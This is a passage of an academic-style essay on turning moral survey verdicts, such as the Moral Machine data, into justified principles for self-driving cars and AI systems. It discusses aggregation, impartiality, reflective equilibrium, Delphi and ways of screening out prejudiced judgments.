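# From survey verdicts to justified AI principles: screening, idealization, deliberation and consistency tests

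## What moral surveys measure and what they leave open

A moral survey presents people with cases and records what they think should happen. In machine ethics, the study of how automated systems ought to treat the people they affect, researchers have used such surveys to learn what the public wants from self-driving cars and, more recently, to check whether language models choose as people do. These surveys produce many verdicts, each of which is one respondent's judgment about one case, such as which group of pedestrians a car should spare. Engineers and regulators need principles, which are general rules that cover many cases, such as "spare no one because of social status". They also need a reason to think the principles are right, and a count of verdicts alone does not provide one. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several ways of getting from verdicts to principles, and they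 disagree about how much of what people say should count.

### The Moral Machine experiment

The best-known survey of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions made in ten languages across 233 countries and territories, and puts the number of participants at over 2.3 million.

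In the task, a self-driving car's brakes fail, and it will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Each group has one to five members drawn from 20 characters, including a baby in a stroller, an elderly man, a homeless person, an executive, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The user clicks on the outcome the car should choose, with no option to treat the parties alike. Critics have disputed how this forced choice affects the answers.

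A session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve test six factors, with two dilemmas for each: species, number of lives, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other is entirely random. The twelve also vary at random in whether sparing a group requires the car to swerve, whether the people at risk are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. These nine factors give about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone met the same one twice. In every dilemma, everyone in the group not spared is certain to die, and the car identifies everyone with certainty. Awad and colleagues concede that neither assumption is realistic, but they needed both to keep the project manageable.

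The respondents were self-selected. Among the 492,921 who filled in an optional questionnaire, most were men, most had been to college, and most were in their 20s and 30s. When the researchers reweighted their American respondents to match census data on gender, age, income and education, every effect kept its direction and rank except the small preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers. This is somewhat reassuring, but the reweighting corrects for only four traits in one country, and it cannot correct for whatever makes a person seek out a game about fatal crashes. The researchers warn policymakers not to take the data as the final word on what societies prefer.

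### What the averages mean

To separate nine factors that vary at once, the researchers computed an average marginal component effect (AMCE) for each. It is the difference one feature makes to the probability that respondents spare a group, averaged over everything else in the dilemma. For age:

AMCE = Σ [P(spare | young, x) − P(spare | elderly, x)] × p(x)

Here x is one combination of all the other features, p(x) is its weight, and the sum runs over all combinations. The value for age is 0.49, which is the difference between the probabilities of sparing the younger and the older group, not the share of people who prefer to save the young. In the age dilemmas, a younger group faced an older one and exactly one of them survived, so the two probabilities add up to roughly 1. Since they differ by 0.49, they must be about 0.75 and 0.25, which means respondents spared the younger group about three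 times in four.

Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, give all nine values:

| Factor | Respondents tended to favour | AMCE |
|---|---|---|
| Species | humans over pets | 0.58 |
| Number | more lives over fewer | 0.51 |
| Age | the young over the elderly | 0.49 |
| Law | lawful over unlawful pedestrians | 0.35 |
| Social status | higher over lower status | 0.35 |
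| Fitness | the fit over the less fit | 0.16 |
| Gender | women over men | 0.12 |
| Relation to the car | pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
| Intervention | staying on course over swerving | 0.06 |

The effect sizes depend on which comparisons the site offered. The "social status" effect, for instance, compares only executives with homeless people, because the researchers left doctors, pregnant women and criminals out of that estimate. They also left out a later batch of dilemmas that compared like with like, such as men with men. Awad and colleagues expect that including these dilemmas at equal weight would halve the effects for species, age, gender, fitness and status, raise the effect for law and leave the effect for number unchanged. They thought this would make the comparison between factors unfair, and perhaps it would. But it would also reduce the age effect to about 0.25, below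 the effect for obeying the law, so age's place among the three strongest preferences depends partly on the design.

An average can also hide exceptions that matter to anyone writing a rule. The preference for humans over pets is the strongest in the table, so "humans before animals" describes the average well, but many respondents did not follow it. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) reports Moral Machine data on dilemmas between a criminal and a dog. Users saved the criminal only 50% of the time if he was crossing legally and 37% if he was crossing illegally. In the matching dilemmas, they saved a homeless person, an old man or an ordinary man between 61% and 81% of the time.

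Preferences also differ between countries. Among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, the researchers found three clusters: a Western one (North America and much of Europe), an Eastern one (Japan and Taiwan, but also Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia) and a Southern one (Latin America, together with France and some territories once under French leadership). The preferences for the young and for people of higher status are much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. These are differences of degree, since every ranked country leans towards the many, the young and the higher in status, as Ng and Kasneci (2026) note in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*.

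### What the authors claimed for the data

Awad and colleagues offered the preferences for sparing humans, more lives and the young as "building blocks" for discussion rather than as a code for cars, and added that policymakers might not endorse them. They compared their results with rules that a German ethics commission on automated driving had proposed in 2017. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life, which matches the survey results. Rule 9 leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, but it forbids any distinction by personal features such as age, which conflicts with the survey's preference for sparing the young (0.49).

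Awad and colleagues say that a government which gives children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a backlash when a car sacrifices a child, but they do not conclude that the commission was wrong. Their case for listening to the public is mostly practical: people who find the rules unacceptable will not buy the cars or put up with them on the road. On how cars should decide, Awad said in MIT News' *How should autonomous vehicles be programmed?*, "We don't know yet how they should do that." Near the end of the paper, however, Awad and colleagues hope that a community will decide what it believes to be right or wrong and that machines will then "unerringly follow these moral preferences". That goes well beyond public acceptance, and the data do not justify it.

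### Three gaps

A regulator who wanted to derive a principle from the table would have to close three separate gaps, and closing one may not narrow the others.

A survey answer may differ from a person's settled view. Each click records a choice made on the spot, with no reason required. The site did offer users a summary of their choices, with sliders to correct it, and more than 99% of the 585,531 who got this offer moved at least one slider. The strong preferences stayed strong, but Paulo and colleagues suspect that people dislike contradicting what they have just done. If so, the sliders understate how much people would revise their views. Users who opened the written descriptions also showed larger effects than those who went by the pictures. Because users chose whether to read the descriptions, it is unclear whether the extra information strengthened their views or people with stronger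 views read more.

Combining individual views into a collective one raises further questions. Some users may have weighed all nine factors and others may have followed a rule such as "always drive straight on", so the average may be a pattern that no respondent holds. The average also depends on how responses are counted. Users could play as long as they liked and the estimates pool decisions, so people who played more count for more, although restricting the data to first sessions changes neither the direction nor the order of the effects. Among the countries in the cluster analysis, the number of respondents ranges from 101 to 448,125. Whether to count decisions, persons or countries is itself a moral question, and so is how to protect minorities. Paulo and colleagues imagine a population that is 70% elderly voting on whether cars should spare the elderly or the young. The Moral Machine's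 users are mostly young. Its older respondents also favoured sparing the young, but they were only the oldest quarter of this young sample.

Even if everyone had thought the matter through and agreed on how to count the answers, what people believe could still be wrong. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that preferences are facts however one aggregates them, and that inferring an "ought" directly from a fact commits what philosophers call the naturalistic fallacy. People may also choose from personal desire or prejudice. In the table, obeying the law and being rich have the same score, 0.35, which doesn't establish whether either belongs in a principle. Respondents in more unequal countries favoured higher-status characters more strongly (a rank correlation of 0.41 across 98 countries). Awad and colleagues suggest that daily contact with inequality may influence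 moral preferences, or that a society's egalitarian norms may shape both its inequality and its moral preferences, but neither explanation would establish whether a car should favour an executive.

Research on language models often overlooks this gap. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures a model's alignment as the distance between its nine AMCE values and the human ones. Other things equal, a model that treats executives and homeless people alike therefore scores worse than one that shares the human preference for sparing executives. Ng and Kasneci are more careful. They also test models against the survey's country scores, but they treat those scores as statistical tendencies and deny that they prescribe anything.

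Moral relativists would see a smaller gap between what people believe is right and what is right, because they hold that the truth of a moral judgment depends on the beliefs or practices of some individual or group. But even a relativist has to establish what the group believes on reflection and how to combine its members' views.

### Considered judgments and reflective equilibrium

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, the philosopher John Rawls (1951) considers how to get from moral judgments to principles, and he starts by restricting whose judgments count. A competent judge has normal intelligence and knows both ordinary facts about the world and the facts of the case. He is reasonable, meaning he follows evidence, looks for reasons on both sides, stays open to changing his mind and tries to allow for his own biases. He can also enter imaginatively into every interest at stake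 and give each the care he would give his own. Rawls does not define competence by the opinions a person holds, because if judges qualified by accepting a principle, their agreement could not support it.

Rawls then restricts which of the competent judges' judgments count as considered. The judge must face no penalty for the verdict and have nothing to gain from it. The conflict of interests must be real, preferably of a familiar kind, and Rawls expressly excludes hypothetical cases. The judge must have looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned must have had a fair chance to state their side. The judge must feel certain of the verdict. The judgment must be stable, meaning that competent judges decide similar cases the same way at other times and places. It must also be intuitive, meaning that the judge did not derive it from an ethical principle, because a judgment derived from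 a principle cannot independently test that principle.

A Moral Machine verdict meets one condition for a considered judgment, since the user has nothing to gain or lose. It fails three others because the cases are hypothetical, the people affected cannot present their sides, and users do not report how sure they feel. On a strict reading, then, none of the 40 million decisions is a considered judgment. Excluding hypothetical cases may be too strict for this subject, because anyone setting rules for crashes in advance has little else to go on, but the other two failures are harder to dismiss.

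Rawls moves from considered judgments to principles by what he calls explication. An explication is a set of principles that a competent person could apply deliberately to reach the same verdict in each case as the judges reached by intuition. Fitting the judgments is one reason to accept a principle. A principle should also be able to win the free agreement of competent judges after open discussion, and to resolve cases that have divided them. The last test is whether a considered judgment that conflicts with the principle sometimes seems mistaken on reflection. Rawls's example is blaming someone for a trait that person could not have changed by choosing to. Many people who do this withdraw the blame when reminded of the rule against it.

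This two-way adjustment is the basic idea of reflective equilibrium, Rawls's later name, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), for the state in which a person's case judgments and principles have been adjusted to each other until they cohere. One of his 1951 principles shows how this might work on the survey. He proposes that the strength of a claim to a good depends on the need that the good can satisfy. Hunger is relevant to a claim on food, but the number of letters in one's surname is not. When equal claims cannot all be met, he would choose between them by something like drawing the highest card. Rawls was not writing about crashes, but if his principle is applied to them, the executive and the homeless person have equal claims to survive. A user who has just spared the executive and finds the principle convincing must give up either that judgment or the principle.

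Rawls held that such a fit creates only a presumption in favor of a principle, not proof that it is true. He bases this presumption on the assumption that people have a capacity for knowing right and wrong, as they do for knowing true and false. Someone who rejects that assumption can accept the procedure as a tidy description of what thoughtful people believe and still ask why a car should act on those beliefs.

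Proposals for moving from survey verdicts to principles use four kinds of step, each of which uses part of Rawls's method. Screening, which the older literature calls laundering, removes or discounts verdicts because of their source or content before anyone counts them. Idealization replaces what people say with an estimate of what they would say under better conditions, such as full information. In deliberation, people answer the questions again after balanced briefing and discussion. A consistency test checks whether a set of verdicts and principles can all be accepted without contradiction. For example, Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) tests screened verdicts against several ethical theories.

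## Counting the verdicts or setting them aside

All four steps assume that public verdicts have some value but need refining before they are used. Two simpler views reject this assumption. On the first, the verdicts should decide the matter as they stand, once they are properly counted. On the second, they are poor evidence of what machines should do, and regulators should reason from ethical or legal principles instead. Few people hold either view without qualification, but the four steps are worthwhile only if both are wrong.

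### The case for counting

Philosophers have argued about moral principles for centuries without agreeing, and carmakers can't wait for agreement before deciding how their cars should act. Starting from this problem, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) argue in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* that a machine can make ethical decisions without agreed principles if its designers aggregate people's opinions about dilemmas.

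The moral argument for counting public verdicts is that it gives each person a say and lets no one overrule the rest. Anyone who removes or reweights verdicts has to use a moral view to do it, and no one's view is neutral in a moral dispute. For example, if a committee discards the preference for sparing the young because it thinks age is irrelevant, it has settled the question by taking a side.

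Noothigattu and colleagues cite a suggestion by Conitzer and colleagues (2017) that aggregating people's verdicts may produce a system morally better than any individual, because idiosyncratic mistakes cancel out. But averaging does not remove a prejudice that most respondents share.

Another practical argument is that crashes that offend the public could derail the industry. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues repeat it in their *Reply to* critics of the Moral Machine. This risk is a strong reason to find out what people would tolerate, but a weaker reason to give them whatever they choose in a survey, because their choices can differ from what they would tolerate. For example, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians, but did not want to buy one.

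### Turning clicks into a voting system

Noothigattu and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the Moral Machine, built a working version of the counting view from 18,254,285 choices that 1,303,778 people made on the site, or about 14 per person. In their data, 23 numbers describe each outcome: whether the people at risk are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many characters there are of each of the 20 types, and how many there are in total.

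They then fitted a separate model to each voter. A voter's model is a list of weights, β, with one weight per feature. The weighted sum β·x gives the average score of an outcome x, and the model adds random noise to each score because people do not choose consistently. The probability that the voter prefers x to another outcome z is:

P(x over z) = Φ(β·x − β·z)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a voter's weights give 1 point for each person saved and another 0.5 if that person is a child. Saving two adults scores 2 and saving one child scores 1.5, so the difference is 0.5 and the model predicts that this voter will save the adults about 69% of the time. The fitting procedure finds the weights that make the voter's actual choices most probable.

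A car has a split second to decide and cannot consult 1.3 million models, so the researchers summarised them in advance. They took the plain average of everyone's weights:

β̄ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N) / N

The last step is to apply a voting rule when a new dilemma arises. The researchers prove that the choice of rule hardly matters in their model, though it is usually contentious because different rules can pick different winners from the same votes. The option with the highest score under the average weights wins or ties for first place under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never makes an option worse off for gaining support. Most familiar rules meet these conditions, including plurality voting and the Borda count, which awards points by rank. The car therefore only has to compute β̄·x for each option and choose the one with the largest value. The researchers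 would let it do this only after every technical way of avoiding the dilemma, and every legal rule that might settle it, had failed.

The averaged model chose the same winner as a Borda count over the individual voter models in 98.2% of tests with two options and 95.1% of tests with ten. These figures measure how much the averaging loses, given the voter models, but they don't test whether the voter models are right. In simulations with invented voters whose true weights the researchers knew, 30 comparisons per voter were enough to find the correct winner 84.3% of the time, and 100 comparisons 92.4%. Those voters had ten features each, while the real ones had 23 and gave only 14 answers on average. The researchers concede that this may be too few answers, and they point to later work that improves the predictions by pooling information across voters. None of the paper's figures measure whether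 the chosen outcome is morally right.

Noothigattu and colleagues also concede that users may be badly informed or hasty, but expect most of this noise to cancel out. They seem less comfortable about the choice of features, and question whether gender and profession should help determine who lives and who dies, and whether the data should also include probabilities and degrees of harm. I think this concession weakens the counting view more than they allow. If a designer deletes "executive" from the list of features, no vote can favour executives, and the designer has corrected the public as surely as a committee would have. Leaving it in is also the designer's decision. In any case, they do not rely purely on counting, since they hope to add ethical and legal principles over time and to fall back on the vote where those principles give no answer.

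The approach looks better in a smaller application. Some of the same researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that has to decide which of several hundred organisations should receive each food donation. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, who knew the work and had to live with the outcome. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the models of their preferences predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. But these voters differ from the Moral Machine's users in exactly the ways that matter to critics, so this result gives little support for counting the verdicts of whoever turns up.

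### What averaging does to minorities

Averaging puts everybody's weights into the same sum. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) considered a population of two groups and examined how often the minority gets its way when the groups disagree. To keep the mathematics clear, they assumed that everyone within a group has the same weights and that the two groups' weights, treated as vectors, have the same magnitude.

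A minority of 30% wins less than 30% of the disputed cases, even if everyone answers honestly, and its share shrinks as the disagreement grows. This is because the average of the two groups' arrows points closer to the majority's arrow than the population shares would suggest. The wider the angle between the arrows, the more cases the groups dispute. At a right angle, where the groups agree on half of all cases, Feffer and colleagues' formula gives a 30% minority about 26% of the disputed ones. At 150 degrees, where they agree on a sixth of all cases, it gives the minority about 13%.

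The problem gets worse when people answer strategically. Whatever weights the minority reports, the majority can adjust its own to bring the average back to what it wants. Sometimes no outcome is stable, meaning that at least one group could always gain by changing its report. When a stable outcome does exist, the majority wins every dispute. I doubt this describes the Moral Machine, whose users were playing a game and had no reason to coordinate. But it would matter if a government announced that users' answers would set the rules.

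The simplest alternative that Feffer and colleagues discuss is random dictatorship, which draws one voter by lot and follows that voter's preferences. Each group's chance of winning is then proportional to its size, and nobody gains by lying. But few people would want a stranger's unfiltered views to decide the outcome of a fatal crash, and Feffer and colleagues say that the method has fundamental shortcomings. Someone therefore has to choose between a method that favours majorities and one that relies on chance, and they can't use the votes to make that choice, because it determines how to interpret them.

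### Delphi

Delphi, a language model described in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), applied crowdsourced judgment to everyday conduct. Given a short description of an act, it returned a verdict such as "it's rude". It was trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a set of 1.7 million judgments by crowdworkers, many about situations from Reddit forums and an advice column. On examples it had not seen, Delphi matched the crowd's judgment 92.8% of the time, against 60.2% for GPT-3. Its verdicts could also reflect small changes in a description. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

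To look for bias, the researchers paired 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities and asked Delphi, for example, whether poor people have the right to own property. They counted any denial as a bias. Delphi denied a right in 1.3% of about 8,000 cases. The rate was 6.1% for identities defined by socio-economic status, such as poor or homeless people, and zero for those defined by gender and sexual orientation. When the statements said that people "should have" the right, the overall rate fell to 0.2%, but homeless people and North Koreans were still among those denied rights. Homeless people also fared badly on the Moral Machine. Neither dataset was designed to disadvantage them, which is consistent with the prejudice being in the answers.

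The public demo received more than four million queries, and many of the answers that people shared were embarrassing. The team selected 78,131 of those queries, many about gender, race or religion, asked crowdworkers to correct Delphi's answers, and trained a new version called Delphi+. The error rate on the human rights test fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. Other researchers used Delphi to steer game-playing agents towards social norms and to detect unsafe dialogue. Others studied which moral principles it had learned.

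In the revised account of the project, which the philosopher Regina Rini co-wrote, the team insists that Delphi only describes moral opinion and does not prescribe. It also concedes that a model trained only on crowd judgments will pick up the crowd's shared prejudices, and calls for general principles of justice to constrain it. This position is far from the counting view. The team had already partly departed from that view in choosing extra training data, since the researchers decided which topics needed correcting, although crowdworkers did the correcting.

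Jiang and colleagues also present their method as a large-scale version of the decision procedure that Rawls proposed in 1951. This seems wrong to me. Rawls admitted only the considered judgments of competent judges, because these restrictions were meant to make the judgments worth collecting. The Norm Bank collects judgments on a larger scale but drops the restrictions and includes every crowdworker's judgment.

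### Asking whether to treat people equally

Even if one accepts the counting view, one still has to ask people the right question, and a forced choice may not be it. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that many of the Moral Machine's users did not want cars to distinguish between people at all but had no way to say so.

In their main study, they recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, in samples roughly representative by age, gender and ethnicity, and kept the 2,352 who passed the attention checks. They asked about policies instead of showing crashes, and varied one factor at a time. For example, one question was whether self-driving cars should be programmed to kill elderly people and save children, or the other way round. One randomly chosen group had only these two options, and its answers closely matched the Moral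 Machine's. The other group could also choose to treat both lives equally. When the choice was between women and men, 87.7% of the first group chose to save women, while 97.9% of the second group chose equal treatment. In the second group, equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more lives or fewer.

The equality option did not mention killing, which could have made it more attractive. In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray therefore reworded it to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% now wanted cars to spare law-abiding people over lawbreakers. In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One considered only features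 of the situation, such as the number of lives and whether the car had to swerve, and the other also considered age, gender and status. Nearly 90% chose the car that ignored personal features.

Bigman and Gray add a thought experiment that I find more damaging to the counting view than any of the percentages. If the Moral Machine had made its users choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that people want racist cars on the road. If that inference is bad for race, it needs further defence for age, gender and class.

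Awad and colleagues reply that the two methods measure different things. The Moral Machine's method, conjoint analysis, varies several features at once and so shows how people trade one priority against another, which a direct question about a single feature cannot. They also point out that users who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it when choosing. If millions had done so, the measured effect of age would have been close to zero. That's true, but it is hard to look at a picture of a child and an old man and decide on some other basis, and nothing on the screen suggested doing so.

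Their complaint about wording is stronger. "Treat the lives of children and elderly people equally" sounds benign, but one could describe the same policy as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Even the milder rewording in Bigman and Gray's second study lowered support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, so answers to the direct questions also depend on framing.

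Awad and colleagues also let users correct a summary of their choices with sliders, on which the midpoint meant equal treatment. The most common position was the midpoint for gender, fitness, swerving and the choice between passengers and pedestrians, but not for species, number of lives, age or legality. Social status was the exception, because users had favoured higher-status characters in the dilemmas but mostly set the slider to equality. If a designer had simply counted the choices in the dilemmas, the car would have favoured higher-status people too. Awad and colleagues accept that the dilemmas may have exposed an implicit bias, and that users would probably be unhappy if cars acted on it.

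Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that "equal treatment" is too unclear to guide a car. If a car must hit either a man or a woman, treating them equally might mean giving each the same chance of survival, or it might only mean that gender plays no part in the decision. They think people want the latter, which they call impartiality, following the philosopher Bernard Gert. Impartiality only determines what the designer should ignore, so the designer still has to add a decision rule, such as choosing at random, staying on course, or alternating between the options from one crash to the next. If the rule is to stay on course and the woman is in the car's path, she dies. This is impartial because a man standing there would also have died, but the two did not have equal chances of survival.

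These rules can also give bad results on their own. Paulo and colleagues describe a car that will kill a mother and her child if it stays on course, but can swerve to save either one, though not both. A car that follows a rule of staying on course kills both. A rule of saving as many lives as possible requires the car to swerve but does not specify which way. One would have to combine the rules, for instance by choosing at random among the options that save the most lives.

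They tested the idea on 102 people, each of whom judged nine dilemmas, with staying on course, random choice or alternation as the third option. Participants chose the impartial option 68% of the time. They chose it most often when it meant staying on course (76%), followed by random choice (67%) and alternation (61%). The result for staying on course is hard to interpret because someone might prefer it out of reluctance to kill actively rather than concern for impartiality, and Paulo and colleagues themselves attribute its appeal to that reluctance. Answers were impartial 90% of the time when the dilemma concerned gender, 74% when it set a doctor against a homeless person, and only 41% when it set a child against an elderly person, where the rest favoured the child.

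The age question has now had several formats. The percentages for Bigman and Gray are those that Paulo and colleagues quote.

| How people were asked about age | Result |
|---|---|
| Moral Machine dilemmas, forced choice | Users spared the younger group about three times in four |
| Moral Machine sliders, midpoint available (Awad and colleagues) | The most common position favoured the young |
| "Treat equally" as a third option (Bigman and Gray, study 1) | 77.3% chose equality |
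| "Without considering" age as a third option (Bigman and Gray, study 2) | 61.1% chose equality |
| A specific impartial rule as a third option (Paulo and colleagues) | 41.2% chose impartiality |

The samples differ, and the last one is small, so the wording may not explain all of the variation in results. Still, anyone who wants the public to decide about age has to choose between formats that give opposite majorities. Awad and colleagues consider the possibility that people have "fragmented, inconsistent preferences that have yet to be solidified". If that's true of age, the public has no settled view for a better survey to uncover. The results for gender and status are much more consistent. Whenever people could say that a car should ignore these features, most of them did, and someone who counts verdicts could reasonably rely on that.

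### The case for setting verdicts aside

The bioethicist John Harris thinks the whole enterprise is misconceived. In *The Immoral Machine* (2020), he accuses the Moral Machine researchers of reckless assumptions about what cars can do and about the nature of morality and law. He reconstructs their reasoning as a series of steps and argues that every one fails. The researchers find out what the public prefers, then claim that cars programmed accordingly have both popular support and the best available solutions. They next presume that the public's agreement gives them a moral licence, and conclude that manufacturers may program cars to spare some people and condemn others.

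The licence is the weakest part of the argument. A homeless pedestrian has not agreed to die in an executive's place, and it's hard to see how other people could agree on his behalf by clicking answers in a survey. Harris's reconstruction is less fair to Awad and colleagues' official position that the data are only material for discussion. But it fits their closing hope that machines will follow a community's moral preferences, and it fits Noothigattu and colleagues' system quite well.

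Peter Singer's objection would apply even if everyone agreed. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), he discusses two versions of the trolley problem. Most people would flip a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it, though each act kills one to save five. Brain imaging by Joshua Greene and colleagues had linked cases like the footbridge to greater activity in areas associated with emotion. Singer suggests that we recoil from pushing a man, but not from flipping a switch, because our ancestors lived in small groups in which violence was close and physical. He argues that whether a way of killing existed a million years ago has no moral importance, so the difference between our reactions has none either.

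This kind of reasoning is called a debunking argument. It explains why people hold a belief without giving any reason to think the belief is true. Singer had already used it against Rawls's method in *Sidgwick and Reflective Equilibrium* (1974). He argued that if our judgments about cases come from discarded religions, or from customs that once helped a group survive, a theory built to fit them will have the same defects. He would rather start from principles that seem to rest on reason, such as that one person's good matters no more than another's, and accept what follows about cases.

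In the Moral Machine, deference to rich people probably has a history unrelated to whether they deserve to survive, and the same may be true of the slight preference for not swerving. But the preference for saving more lives has a history too. Singer thinks we can keep it because it looks like a product of reasoning rather than of an evolved reaction. Selim Berker objects in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that the brain scans then add nothing to the argument, which rests on the judgment that physical closeness makes no moral difference. We reach that judgment by thinking about it, much as we reach the verdicts that Singer wants to discard.

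Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, criticize averaging moral judgments, using the first version of Delphi as their example. In 1907, Francis Galton reported that the mean of fairgoers' guesses at the weight of an ox was very nearly right. Talat and colleagues call it a category error to treat morality this way, because a moral question has no checkable answer like the ox's weight. An average of moral judgments tends to reflect the majority or the status quo, and majorities can be wrong. As an example, they cite parts of Europe where most of the population is hostile to Roma people.

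I think the example is better than the diagnosis. If moral questions had no right answers, it would be hard to say what the majority is wrong about. If they do have right answers, the ox still doesn't support the counting view. The errors of Galton's visitors cancelled because they had no common reason to guess too high or too low, whereas people who have grown up with the same prejudice err in the same direction. We can reject the average for that reason without deciding whether moral truth exists.

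They also deny that a system like Delphi can stay purely descriptive. Calling an act wrong, unlike reporting that 80% of people disapprove of it, prescribes a judgment to the user, whatever the system's makers intended. Societies change their moral views through argument, as with slavery and homosexuality, so people need to be able to contest the norms that govern them. They cannot argue with an average, and nobody in particular is accountable for it. Talat and colleagues call this "populism without democracy". The charge fits a car that computes β̄·x in the instant before a crash, but it would apply less to a legislature that consulted a survey, debated it and published its reasons.

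Germany has come closest to setting verdicts aside in practice. The 2017 ethics commission, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, based its ban on distinctions by personal features on human dignity and didn't ask what most people would choose. Rule 9 lists age, gender and physical or mental constitution among these features. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, although it allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. In 2021, parliament wrote a similar ban into the road traffic law. When a danger to human life is unavoidable, a car's accident-avoidance system may not weigh lives by personal characteristics.

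A rule like this protects individuals from being sacrificed for who they are. Counting verdicts cannot provide that protection, which would be worthless to them if it lapsed whenever a majority preferred somebody else. The rule also seems fairly popular. Bigman and Gray cite it as an example of the preference for equality that their participants expressed, and most people polled directly would have cars ignore gender and fitness. Public agreement is doubtful only on age.

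### Theories rest on intuitions too

Defenders of public input can reasonably reply that ethical theories also depend on intuitions. Philosophers routinely reject a principle because of what it implies about a case. For example, the usual objection to simple utilitarianism is that it would let a surgeon kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. This objection works only if one trusts the verdict that the surgeon acts wrongly. Singer's starting points are also intuitions, though more abstract ones. Setting aside 40 million public verdicts in favour of a theory may therefore mean preferring the verdicts of a few hundred philosophers, most of them highly educated and from a handful of countries. Their judgments about cases also shift with the order in which they read them.

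A philosopher can answer that the number of people who share a verdict doesn't matter. Philosophical intuitions have had to survive decades of published criticism, and their holders have had to give reasons and face counterexamples, while the Moral Machine's users gave no reasons and faced no objections. This seems to me a real difference, but it depends on how much a judgment has been tested, not on whether a philosopher made it. A bus driver's verdict that had survived the same criticism would deserve the same weight, and a philosopher's untested hunch about a crash deserves no more weight than anyone else's untested answer.

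The German ban can also be defended as legitimate law, because an elected parliament adopted it and a later one can repeal it. This does not show that the ban is ethically sound, since a parliament could have used the same procedure to legislate a preference for the young. Anyone who thinks such a law would have been unjust must base that view on judgments that somebody has found convincing.

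## Screening out verdicts that rest on prejudice

Someone who doesn't want to rely only on counting verdicts or only on theory can use public verdicts but exclude some of them. If people would sacrifice a pedestrian because they despise him, it is hard to see why their verdicts should help decide what a self-driving car does. The same problem arises when developers train a machine on human choices. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asks whether the data should exclude the behaviour of people who are clearly unethical.

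Legal and political philosophers proposed filters for prejudiced verdicts decades ago, in disputes about criminal law and social welfare. Some filters test the reason a person gives for a verdict, some test its source (the person or motive behind it), and some test its content. These filters require different information and often remove different verdicts.

### Testing the reason

In 1957, a British government committee recommended that the law stop punishing men for consensual homosexual acts in private. The judge Patrick Devlin attacked the committee's reasoning in a 1959 lecture, *The Enforcement of Morals*. He thought a society could use the criminal law to defend its shared morality, and that the feelings of the ordinary juror showed what that morality was. The juror did not have to give reasons for those feelings. But Devlin also warned that a law that looks arbitrary loses respect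 once the indignation behind it subsides.

Ronald Dworkin replied in *Lord Devlin and the Enforcement of Morals* (1966) that widespread disgust may not amount to a moral position at all. Suppose a man votes against a candidate for being homosexual and says that homosexuality is immoral. If someone asks him why, Dworkin thinks that four kinds of answer will not do:

- He may appeal to something that the ground rules of moral argument exclude, which is what Dworkin means by prejudice. The most important rule is that nobody is morally inferior because of a physical, racial or other trait that he cannot help having.
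- He may report an emotional reaction, such as that homosexuals make him sick. Moral positions can be passionate, but the position has to justify the feeling and not the other way round.
- He may rely on a factual claim that is false and so implausible that he would never accept such poor evidence on another subject.
- He may only repeat what others believe, which Dworkin calls parroting.

An answer that avoids all four faults can still fail if the man does not apply it consistently. For example, if he condemns homosexual sex because it cannot produce children but has no objection to contraception, he has cited a principle he does not hold. Dworkin did not demand a worked-out theory, and he accepted that someone might sincerely regard a position as self-evident. But he wanted legislators to examine a supposed moral consensus this way before acting on it.

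One can apply these tests in a conversation but not to the Moral Machine's data, which record users' choices without their reasons. A user who spared the executive may have thought that homeless people are worth less, felt disgust at them, believed that most of them are criminals, or assumed that everyone would choose the same way. Or he may have reasoned that many people's jobs depended on the executive. Dworkin's test for false beliefs also discards a verdict that rests on one, whereas idealization would estimate what the person would say without the mistake.

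### Testing the source

A filter can also examine where a verdict comes from. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) describes a comparison by the economist Amartya Sen that shows why this might matter. In one society, the government taxes a rich person to help a poor one. In another, it lets the poor person torture the rich one, and the poor person enjoys it. Sen stipulates that each person is equally satisfied in both societies. A theory based only on how satisfied people are therefore cannot distinguish between the two societies, although almost everyone would.

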